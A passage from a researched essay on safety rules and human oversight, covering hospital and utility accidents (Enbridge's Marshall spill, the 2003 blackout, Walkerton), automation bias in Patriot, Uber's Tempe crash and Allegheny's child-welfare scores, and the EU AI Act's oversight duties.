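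On average, the programme made performance worse, as measured by nurses' survey answers about whether their work areas were improving. Plausibly, asking people about problems raises their hopes, and a manager who then does nothing confirms that speaking up is pointless. Nurses may also have become more aware of problems they had previously worked around, which would lower their ratings even if care stayed the same.

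Results were better where hospitals made senior managers responsible for making sure someone fixed the problems staff had raised. They were also better in work areas that began with easy problems, probably because those areas solved more problems. Areas that concentrated on the problems they considered most valuable to solve did not gain. Tucker and Singer concluded that managers' presence helped only when it led to active problem-solving.

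Random selection supports the finding about the average but not the differences between work areas, because nobody assigned managers at random to take responsibility. Managers who took it may have been more capable or had more money to spend. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments in which someone kept checking whether supervisors had changed their conduct. It also suggests a practical test of an executive's commitment. Ward staff who report a broken medicine cabinet, for example, can see within a month whether anyone has repaired it.

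### Orders with penalties

The strongest evidence that outside authority can change a workplace comes from California, where the state's safety regulator randomly chose some sites in hazardous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

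Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% interval for the fall in injury rates is wide, about 2% to 16%, and its lower end is a small effect. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or sales or put companies out of business. Employers did not choose whether to be in the inspected group, so enthusiasm for safety cannot explain the gap here, though it might in South Carolina.

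An inspector who finds a missing machine guard can fine the employer and require it to fit one, whereas Ontario's ministry collected the hospitals' own reports. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the two results, but guards are also easier to inspect than surgical conversations. An official can check a guard on any day, while a surgical team could complete its checklist carefully for a visitor and rush through it the next morning. The California study also measured ordinary injuries, which were a poor guide to the risk of explosions at BP's refineries, and it tested a regulator's authority over employers rather than an executive's authority over staff.

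No researcher has randomly assigned similar organisations to be either ordered or invited to adopt a control. Without that experiment, nobody can separate the effect of choosing a control from differences that already existed between volunteers and other organisations. The studies do support the narrower conclusion that reported use is a poor substitute for observed use. A ministry could send observers to a random sample of operations and compare deaths at hospitals where teams actually paused with deaths at hospitals where they did not. As with the placebo pills, the two groups of hospitals might still differ in other ways, so the ministry would also need to choose at random which hospitals received help with training and feedback.

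## Utility accidents and who had stopped following the rules

Serious utility accidents are rare, so researchers have to rely on official investigations, whereas hospitals can compare thousands of operations. Five accidents at North American utilities left enough evidence to ask the same questions about each: whether a rule existed, whether operators knew it, whether they had the authority and equipment to stop the system, who departed from the rule first, and what the authorities ordered afterwards.

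### The ten-minute rule at Marshall

Enbridge runs its pipelines in the American Midwest from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. When one of them broke in Minnesota in March 1991, staff blamed the alarms on faulty instruments and on column separation, a pocket of vapour that can form in a pipeline when the pressure falls. They kept pumping for more than an hour, and 1.7 million gallons of crude oil escaped. The spill led the company to adopt its ten-minute rule.

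On 25 July 2010 an Enbridge pipeline broke in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, and the control room made the same mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next 17 hours from recordings and interviews. The pipe failed at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown, so the falling pressure looked like part of the shutdown. Within five minutes the leak-detection software raised its most serious alarm. An analyst who interpreted these alarms attributed it to column separation. The alarm soon cleared by itself, as such alarms did whenever the oil stopped moving. One of the two shift leads who took over that evening said that nobody told him about the alarm.

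The new shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the same kind of alarm returned eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. After ten minutes the operator reported that there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall. The rule required him to stop, but a shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping. A colleague then pointed out a draft procedure, circulated for comment two months earlier, under which staff could estimate how long a vapour gap would take to fill and start the ten-minute count only after that. The line ran for about an hour. By then oil was entering it at nearly 400,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague there that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

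The on-call supervisor approved a second attempt to start the line, which lasted half an hour. The terminal operator later told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst of a possible leak. The third shift noticed the original pressure drop and asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. He saw no need because nobody had called to complain, and he was content for the control room to restart the line. Residents had been calling emergency services about the smell since the previous evening. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and staff began closing valves within minutes.

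The two restarts put 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill. Ten minutes of pumping at the highest rate would have added about 66,000 gallons. If staff had obeyed the rule the first time and left the line shut until someone inspected it, the spill would have been nearly three-quarters smaller.

Habit explains why they carried on better than fear does. The NTSB found that operators had the final authority to stop the flow without repercussions, and the rule was familiar enough to have a nickname. Control-room staff consulted the analysts between 1.6 and 4.2 times in an average 12-hour shift in 2010, and one analyst said that column separation, the harmless explanation, accounted for three calls in five. At that rate the analysts would have handled roughly 700 to 1,800 such calls a year, whereas few of the operators and shift leads had ever experienced a rupture. But this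 pipeline had produced only three column-separation alarms since the previous summer, none of them near Marshall, where the ground is fairly flat and vapour pockets are unlikely. Staff could have looked this up before the restarts, but nobody did.

The case also complicates the idea that decisions should pass to whoever knows most. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although his expertise was in the leak-detection software, not in running the pipeline. His written instructions were to tell the shift lead that the software was unreliable during column separation, and that the decision to start the line belonged to the operator. He later told investigators that checking the pressures was the operator's job, but the operator and shift lead had treated his explanation as the answer. Enbridge had trained its operators individually, never in teams with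 analysts and shift leads, and required only the operators to requalify.

It is less clear who first departed from the rule. One operator told the NTSB that staff had grown used to exceeding ten minutes, and the Board compared this to the drift at NASA before the Challenger accident. Managers had also circulated the looser draft without forbidding its use, yet they were confident that any leak would be small because the rule limited pumping to ten minutes. Their safety management system did not cover the rule, because it dealt with safety at work sites, not pipeline operations.

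Managers had more influence over the pipe. A 2005 inspection had detected the defect that later failed, but Enbridge left the pipe in the ground. The company required a smaller safety margin for cracks than for corrosion, and the NTSB concluded that applying the corrosion margin would have led engineers to dig up the pipe. Digging it up would have prevented the spill, and control room staff had no say in that decision.

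After the accident, Enbridge prohibited supervisors and operators from overriding approved procedures, and moved three operators and two shift leads out of the control room. A legal settlement with the US environmental regulator, the EPA (2016), went further by requiring three people to assess each leak alarm: the operator, an analyst and a senior technical adviser. If they cannot rule out a leak in ten minutes, the operator must shut the line "immediately, and without further consultation or notification". To dismiss an alarm sooner, the operator needs the adviser's agreement, and the team must account for the missing oil. The settlement made it harder to keep the line running than to stop it, whereas in 2010 staff could continue on one analyst's word. Staff cannot hide the alarm window, and the alarm sounds again after ten minutes, but a person still has to stop the pipeline.

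Enforcement continued for years. The Star Tribune's *EPA fines Enbridge $6.7 million for response to pipeline-safety issues* reports that the company called most of the later fines administrative and said safety had never been at risk.

### Silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The blackout started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, where three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The control-room operators did not know that the lines had failed. Their alarm software had stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. without alerting them, so the lack of alarms made the grid seem normal. More than 90 minutes passed before they suspected anything, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry's reliability council.

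FirstEnergy's computer technicians knew something was wrong before the operators did, because automatic messages alerted them when the servers running the alarm software crashed. They restarted the servers shortly after three o'clock, but this did not bring the alarms back. The technicians did not tell the operators about the crash or ask them whether the alarms were working again. When operators at a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly failed, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm to match the report and did not act on it.

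Industry guidelines gave a control room 30 minutes to return the grid to a secure condition after losing an important line. The first of the three lines failed at 3:05 p.m. and the blackout began to spread at about 4:06, so the operators had time to comply, but they did not know that the 30 minutes had started. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* noted that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep them informed of whether their monitoring tools worked. NERC added that no specific procedure required the company to warn the regional coordinator if those tools failed.

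NERC nevertheless called the operators "complicit in this deficiency" because they had failed to notice that the alarms had stopped. This is only partly fair, because people can reasonably take an absence of alarms as good news unless something prompts them to check. A test alarm every few minutes would have prompted them, but managers or software engineers would have had to arrange it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that FirstEnergy could still have contained the failure by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in time would have been enough, while the blackout cut off about 61,800. But an operator who had done this would have had trouble proving afterwards that a disaster had been coming.

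The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) addressed both the company's incentives and the operator's. It asked governments to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for companies that broke them, and the US Congress did so in 2005. It also recommended legal protection for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines, and asked regulators to state publicly that cutting off customers in this way is not a sign of failure. This protection resembles the Navy's treatment of sailors who wrongly halt flight operations. The protection would probably have made no difference in Ohio that afternoon, because the operators did not understand how bad the situation was until it was too late, but it may matter more in a control room with working alarms.

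### False readings at Walkerton

In May 2000 bacteria from farm manure entered a well that supplied Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The Walkerton Inquiry, led by a judge, found many improper practices at the town's water utility. Operators used too little chlorine and sometimes none. They mislabelled the water samples they sent for testing. They also wrote invented chlorine measurements on the daily operating sheets instead of taking the readings that would have shown whether the water was safe.

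Of the five accidents, Walkerton offers the clearest evidence against the frontline operators. They knew they were supposed to measure the chlorine and had the equipment to do it. The Walkerton Inquiry established that when government investigators arrived, the operators altered the record sheets to conceal that the system had run without chlorination. However, they believed the well water was safe and drank it untreated, and some residents disliked the taste of chlorine. The province had licensed the manager, Stan Koebel, on the basis of his existing job, without an examination.

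Others had good opportunities to catch them. A government inspection in 1998 found that the utility was taking too few samples, was not monitoring its chlorine levels and lacked proper training records. *Written Submissions Regarding Part I of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2001), by the Canadian advocacy group Probe International, quotes the inspection's instruction that no further action was required. It also cites testimony that officials had removed Walkerton from a list of utilities due for legal orders because the utility had promised to conform. The Walkerton Inquiry found that the utility's commissioners, who supervised Koebel, learned of the inspection findings and did nothing. They accepted his word that he would correct the problems. The invented readings were almost always 0.5 or 0.75 milligrams per litre, a pattern that anyone reading a few weeks of sheets might have questioned.

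The Walkerton Inquiry's *Summary of the Report* concludes that the outbreak would probably have been much smaller if operators had measured the chlorine at the contaminated well every day. Equipment that measured chlorine and cloudiness continuously would have prevented it. The inquiry blamed the environment ministry for the missing equipment because the ministry's approvals and inspections had not required it and the operators lacked the training to see that the well needed it.

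CUPE, a union of Canadian public employees, emphasised the inquiry's finding that budget cuts at the ministry had weakened its oversight. CUPE has an obvious interest in that finding, but the judge reached it after hearing from the ministry's own staff. Ontario later made its drinking-water guidelines binding and required operators like Koebel to pass examinations. Koebel pleaded guilty to a criminal offence and was sentenced to a year in jail.

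### Davis-Besse and San Bruno

FirstEnergy also owned Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant where acid ate through most of the reactor's steel lid. The plant was still shut for repairs on the day of the blackout. The plant's rules required staff to remove acid deposits and examine the metal underneath. Staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000 but did not clean it completely before managers restarted the reactor. Rust particles later clogged air filters in the building so quickly that workers changed them every couple of days instead of about once a month.

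Control-room operators at Davis-Besse could shut down the reactor at any time, but measured leakage stayed within the legal limit and they had no alarm for the lid's condition. Engineers had proposed since 1990 to cut larger openings in the structure above the lid so that staff could inspect and clean it properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. The owner's investigation blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that regulators required. Prosecutors also pursued people below management, and juries convicted two former members of the engineering staff over misleading statements to the regulator about the lid's condition. The company paid $28 million to settle its own case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered lid inspections at similar reactors and required yearly outside assessments at Davis-Besse, including of its safety culture.

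A PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010, killing eight people and destroying 38 houses. The pipe had a defective weld from the 1950s, but the company's records described that section as seamless, so engineers relying on the records had no reason to look for a bad weld. Nobody in the control room could have known about it either.

PG&E's operators had an emergency plan, but the NTSB found that it defined their roles poorly. Staff gave conflicting instructions about whether to close one set of valves remotely, and the supervising engineer was slow to get involved. Operators could not close the valves nearest the break from the control room, so mechanics had to drive out and turn them by hand, and the gas burned for about 95 minutes. The NTSB recommended automatic or remotely controlled valves, which would have made the response depend much less on team coordination.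 In 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation.

### Asking California's utility workers before the next accident

Accident reports come too late to protect the people who were hurt. After utility equipment started a series of deadly wildfires, California decided to measure safety culture at its electricity companies during normal operation. A 2019 law assigned the work to a state office now called Energy Safety, and the first assessments appeared in autumn 2021, according to the CPUC, the state's utilities commission.

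In that first round a contractor, DEKRA, surveyed the workforce and interviewed staff, while managers assessed themselves and submitted supporting documents. Energy Safety wanted PG&E's results to cover both worker injuries and wildfire prevention. These are separate matters, as was clear at BP's Texas City refinery, which had a low injury rate before its 2005 explosion.

In December 2025 Energy Safety released its latest reports on nine companies. PG&E (2026) told regulators that its report, for the 2024 assessment, made four recommendations, the first being that leaders should take more ownership of safety. The law now requires the state to do its assessments every two years instead of annually. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 8386.2* (2026), a separate independent evaluator must also examine each company, with updates at least every five years, and the company may not pass the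 cost on to its customers.

Pairing a workforce survey with a management self-assessment can reveal where managers and field crews disagree, as BP's survey did at Toledo. But Energy Safety announced the 2025 reports without any such comparison, and a recommendation about leadership does not show whether PG&E's managers and line workers described the same problem. Energy Safety's *Safety Culture Assessments* describes a plan to follow each company over time, but comparing years is even harder because the office has revised its guidelines for successive rounds, so a change in results may partly reflect a change in method.

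A company that agrees to carry out the recommendations meets one of the conditions for a state safety certificate, which makes it easier to recover wildfire costs. Because the certificate depends on agreeing and not on the score, managers have little reason to coach workers to give flattering answers, but the certificate also does little to reward a company whose culture improves. The state could strengthen the arrangement by asking field crews about a sample of the promised changes that were meant to help them.

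### How far investigators can separate the causes

The engineer Jens Rasmussen pointed out that investigators can always ask what caused a cause, and that they tend to stop when they reach something they know how to fix. Where they stop depends partly on their powers. The NTSB cannot punish anyone and mainly issues recommendations, usually to companies, regulators and industry bodies, so it has good reason to look past the operator to the organisation. A prosecutor has to prove what particular people knew and did, which may be easier with an engineer's signature than with a decade of budget decisions. Davis-Besse led to both organisational and individual accounts of largely the same events.

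Comparing how much harm each control would have prevented also favours blaming those at the top, though it looks more objective. At Marshall, obeying the ten-minute rule would have limited the spill, while repairing the pipe would have prevented it. Likewise, daily readings at Walkerton would have limited the outbreak, while continuous monitors would have prevented it. Operators' controls usually take effect after some harm has begun, so operators' failures will nearly always look less fundamental. Better equipment is still not always the best investment, because a company cannot find every crack and the ten-minute rule exists for the ones it misses.

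Hindsight affects judgments about who stopped following the rule first. The NTSB's evidence that exceeding the ten-minute limit was normal at Enbridge consists of one operator's account and the events of that morning. The company's logs could have shown how many starts had exceeded the limit without a leak, which supervisors had approved them, and whether the practice began before or after managers started work on the looser draft. Exceedances clustered under a few shift leads would point to supervisors, while an even spread across shifts would suggest a problem with the rule or the alarms.

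Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after voltage on the grid rose out of control. In June, the Spanish government reported that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few power plants capable of controlling the voltage, and that several plants paid to control it had done less than the rules required. Red Eléctrica and the plants' owners blamed each other. Both could be right, because each had relied on the other to provide a margin of safety.

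For the five North American accidents, the answers about what the rules were and what people could do are therefore more certain than the answers about who first stopped following the rules.

| Accident | Rule | Did operators know it? | Could they stop the system? | Earliest known departure | Ordered or recommended afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, 2010 | Shut down after ten unexplained minutes | Yes | Yes, with full authority | Control staff, by habit; managers tolerated it | Shutdown without consultation; a second person's agreement to dismiss an alarm |
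| Blackout, 2003 | Secure the grid within 30 minutes; none for dead alarms | Yes, but not that it applied | Yes, by cutting off customers, but they lacked working alarms | The company, which neglected trees and monitoring tools | Mandatory rules; protection for operators who cut off customers |
| Walkerton, 2000 | Chlorinate and measure daily | Yes, but not the danger | Yes, but they lacked continuous monitors | Operators, over many years; the ministry failed to follow up | Binding standards; examinations for operators |
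| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Remove acid deposits and inspect the metal | Yes | Yes, but no alarm showed the damage | Plant staff and managers, by 2000 at the latest | Lid inspections; yearly outside assessments |
| San Bruno, 2010 | Keep accurate pipe records; follow the emergency plan | Partly, as roles were unclear | Not quickly, because nearby valves were manual | The company, through its pipe records | Automatic or remotely controlled valves |

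## Why supervising an automated system is harder than following a rule

The rules that utility operators broke at least specified when to act. Enbridge's staff had to stop the line if a problem went unexplained for ten minutes, and FirstEnergy's had half an hour to secure the grid. A person supervising an automated system has to step in when it is wrong and otherwise leave it alone, but often has no such trigger, because the system seldom signals its own errors. FirstEnergy's operators were in this position in 2003, when their alarm software stopped working without their knowledge.

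The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than people, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave that person the parts of the job they could not automate, which are often the hardest.

### Boredom, false alarms and fading skill

After US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked researchers how crews could be alert at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that people find it very difficult to stay vigilant for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and he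 considers it unrealistic to expect them to.

When an alarm does sound, it is usually false. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99% of real emergencies and only 1% of harmless situations, and that one situation in 10,000 is a real emergency. These figures are invented, and few real alarms are so accurate. In 10,000 situations the alarm will sound about 101 times, and about one of those alarms will be real. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 99% of the times it sounds, so experience will seem to confirm that ignoring alarms is sensible.

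Operators' skills also fade. Hawley writes that operators who no longer control a system directly are slower to notice that something is abnormal and to take over. Simulators can provide practice, but it is hard to train people for the extreme situations that require a skilled person to intervene.

Operators often cannot see the reasons for a machine's decision, and showing them the reasons may not help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies which found that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. In one experiment, people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its mistakes.

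### Automation bias and complacency

Automation complacency means failing to monitor a system adequately, typically because it seldom fails. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system did not alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it.

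Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. They found that operators become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and beginners are susceptible, and bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Reliability makes the problem worse, because people are less likely to detect failures when failures are rare.

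People can also trust a system too little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe "algorithm aversion", in which people stop using a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is more accurate than they are. Researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasting, where any method will sometimes be wrong, and automation bias in tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer.

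Automation bias also affects people who use chatbots. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half the doctors advice with planted errors on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received the original advice.

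The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show that doctors would do better without it. The model, GPT-4o, is also outdated. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the older research suggests that doctors would then be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode.

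In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot missile system against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident. He warned in a 1992 paper against trusting automation too much, but the Army then shortened crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down. Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could recheck the target before anything fired. Days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units below him to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. There was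 no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three airmen.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. They trained largely through rote drills, and their commanders encouraged them to trust the system without question. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience a "warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy it.

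Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, describes a stricter approach in *Army of None* (2018). The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships, also has an automatic mode. A ship's captain and senior crew decide in advance which kinds of target the system may engage automatically and under what conditions, and test those settings before relying on them. A physical switch prevents any launch until someone turns it. Aegis crews therefore treat the automation as a set of instructions they wrote and are answerable for, unlike Patriot crews, who treated it as an authority.

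Most of these differences came from Army commanders, who chose the operating mode, the length of training and how soon people moved on to other jobs. Crews contributed their skill and their willingness to doubt the screen, but both depended on how long the Army kept them in the role. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer. Crews were still making similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

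Hawley had warned the Army and been ignored, so he has some stake in this account, although the Army's own inquiry also criticised the rote drills. Scharre's description of Aegis relies heavily on what Navy officers told and showed him, and nobody has compared the two systems' error rates under similar conditions. The Navy also had a worse disaster in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. People were fully in control of that launch, but members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them when the ship's system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

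### The test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

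Uber prohibited operators from using phones and could dismiss them for it. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage unless someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but nobody knows how many it missed. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no reprimands and had recently received a performance award.

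Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber merged the two jobs to run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet made recording easier. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, and the operator would probably have been less inclined to watch television with a colleague beside her.

The company also relied on operators to cover known gaps in the software. It trained them to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, which the software could not predict. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, then kept changing its classification of her and discarding her previous path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for a second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted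 its own emergency braking system, but Uber's engineers had disabled it in self-driving mode because of possible radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements.

Uber's test division had no safety department and no safety management system, which is a formal process for finding risks and checking that controls work. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no background in safety management. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The operator was watching television, and the NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had already caught 18 other people using phones, so it had reason to expect more distraction.

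Uber later put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

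A fault in a Pennsylvania child-welfare system produced more encouraging evidence. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score the risk to a child from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Staff could still close the case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

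The county later discovered that database errors had been feeding the tool incorrect inputs, often zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores staff saw. The study covered about 11,800 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls in which staff had no discretion.

Staff used the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls, but more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones. However, they did not follow it blindly. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

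Supervisors must therefore have approved closing about a third of the "mandatory" cases. The county had made it harder, but not impossible, to disagree with a high score, and supervisors did not simply defer to the tool. Still, staff investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled as mandatory cases. Outside the top scores, staff were also much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

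The researchers measured staff decisions against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, but they also checked what happened after investigation. In the 11-to-15 group, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had apparently noticed real signs of risk. They may have done so without realising that a score was wrong, by giving more weight to what the caller said. The study was retrospective, so it cannot show which part of the county's arrangements made the difference.

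### Can a human overseer excuse a bad system?

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, accepts the Allegheny result but considers it an exception. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that human involvement be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. London police officers, for example, judged the matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that these overrides were harsher for Black defendants.

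Green's more original claim is that requiring oversight can do harm even when everyone complies. Having a human reviewer reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and when the system fails, the reviewer takes the blame. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the detective was disciplined, although the chief had said that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the impact as a car's crumple zone does, but protect the machine rather than the driver. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also uses the term.

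A reviewer can make an automated system's results worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 4% of its correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |

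The same reviewer improves results when the system's error rate is above about 9% and worsens them when it is below that. A reviewer therefore has to become more discerning as the system improves, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony.

One reply is that this arithmetic counts all errors equally, when a reviewer who introduces 38 minor errors but prevents one death may be worth having. A technical fault like Allegheny's can also raise a good system's error rate overnight, and without a reviewer nobody may notice. Green does not propose removing people, and he agrees that better design might help, such as asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's. But he objects to treating oversight as a reason to approve a system. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval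 before they start.

Others would keep the overseer but change the institution around them. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, by the legal scholar Johann Laux, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and looks for oversight designs that do not depend on trusting them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, warned in 2025 that adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. It then recommended ways for organisations to make oversight effective. Both accept much of Green's evidence. They differ from him mainly on whether an agency can repair oversight after adopting a system, or should have to prove beforehand that oversight works.

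### What an overseer needs

The cases suggest five requirements, the first of which is enough time to intervene. Uber's car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking, but its software detected the coming collision only 1.2 seconds ahead. An operator who waited for the software to detect it could not have stopped in time. An organisation should therefore measure the time available from when a person could reasonably know that something is wrong. If that time is too short, the organisation needs an engineered control instead.

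The overseer also needs information from outside the system. Allegheny's staff could hear the caller and open the original records, which still contained the correct family history. The Patriot officer had a false track from the system's own radar and, as far as Hawley's account shows, little to check it against. De-Arteaga and colleagues speculate that if Allegheny's tool had displayed its inputs, staff might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

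Skill is harder to supply because automation gradually removes the practice that builds it. Allegheny's staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, and it is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well. An agency could protect the skill by having staff decide some cases without a score.

Permission to disagree with an automated system is less useful when disagreeing is difficult. Allegheny required a supervisor's signature to close a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one, which made it easier to err on the side of protecting a child. Managers can choose which kind of mistake to make easier, but they have to tolerate the mistakes that result.

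An overseer also has to pay attention. The operator in Tempe had a clear view of the road, three weeks' training and full authority to brake, but none of this helped because she was not looking. Managers can check for this by inserting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch, as airport security agencies do when they project images of fake weapons into baggage scans. These tests also give people something to find during long quiet periods. The tests have to resemble real failures closely, or overseers will learn to recognise only the tests.

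## Companies and agencies that use AI: ordered oversight and actual oversight

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, requires companies to give overseers the means to do their job, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch mistakes.

### What European law will require

The Act's main oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. The provider must also enable them to stay aware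 of automation bias, but this is a modest safeguard because training does not remove the bias.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their own work. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. Deployers that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

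None of this applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope.

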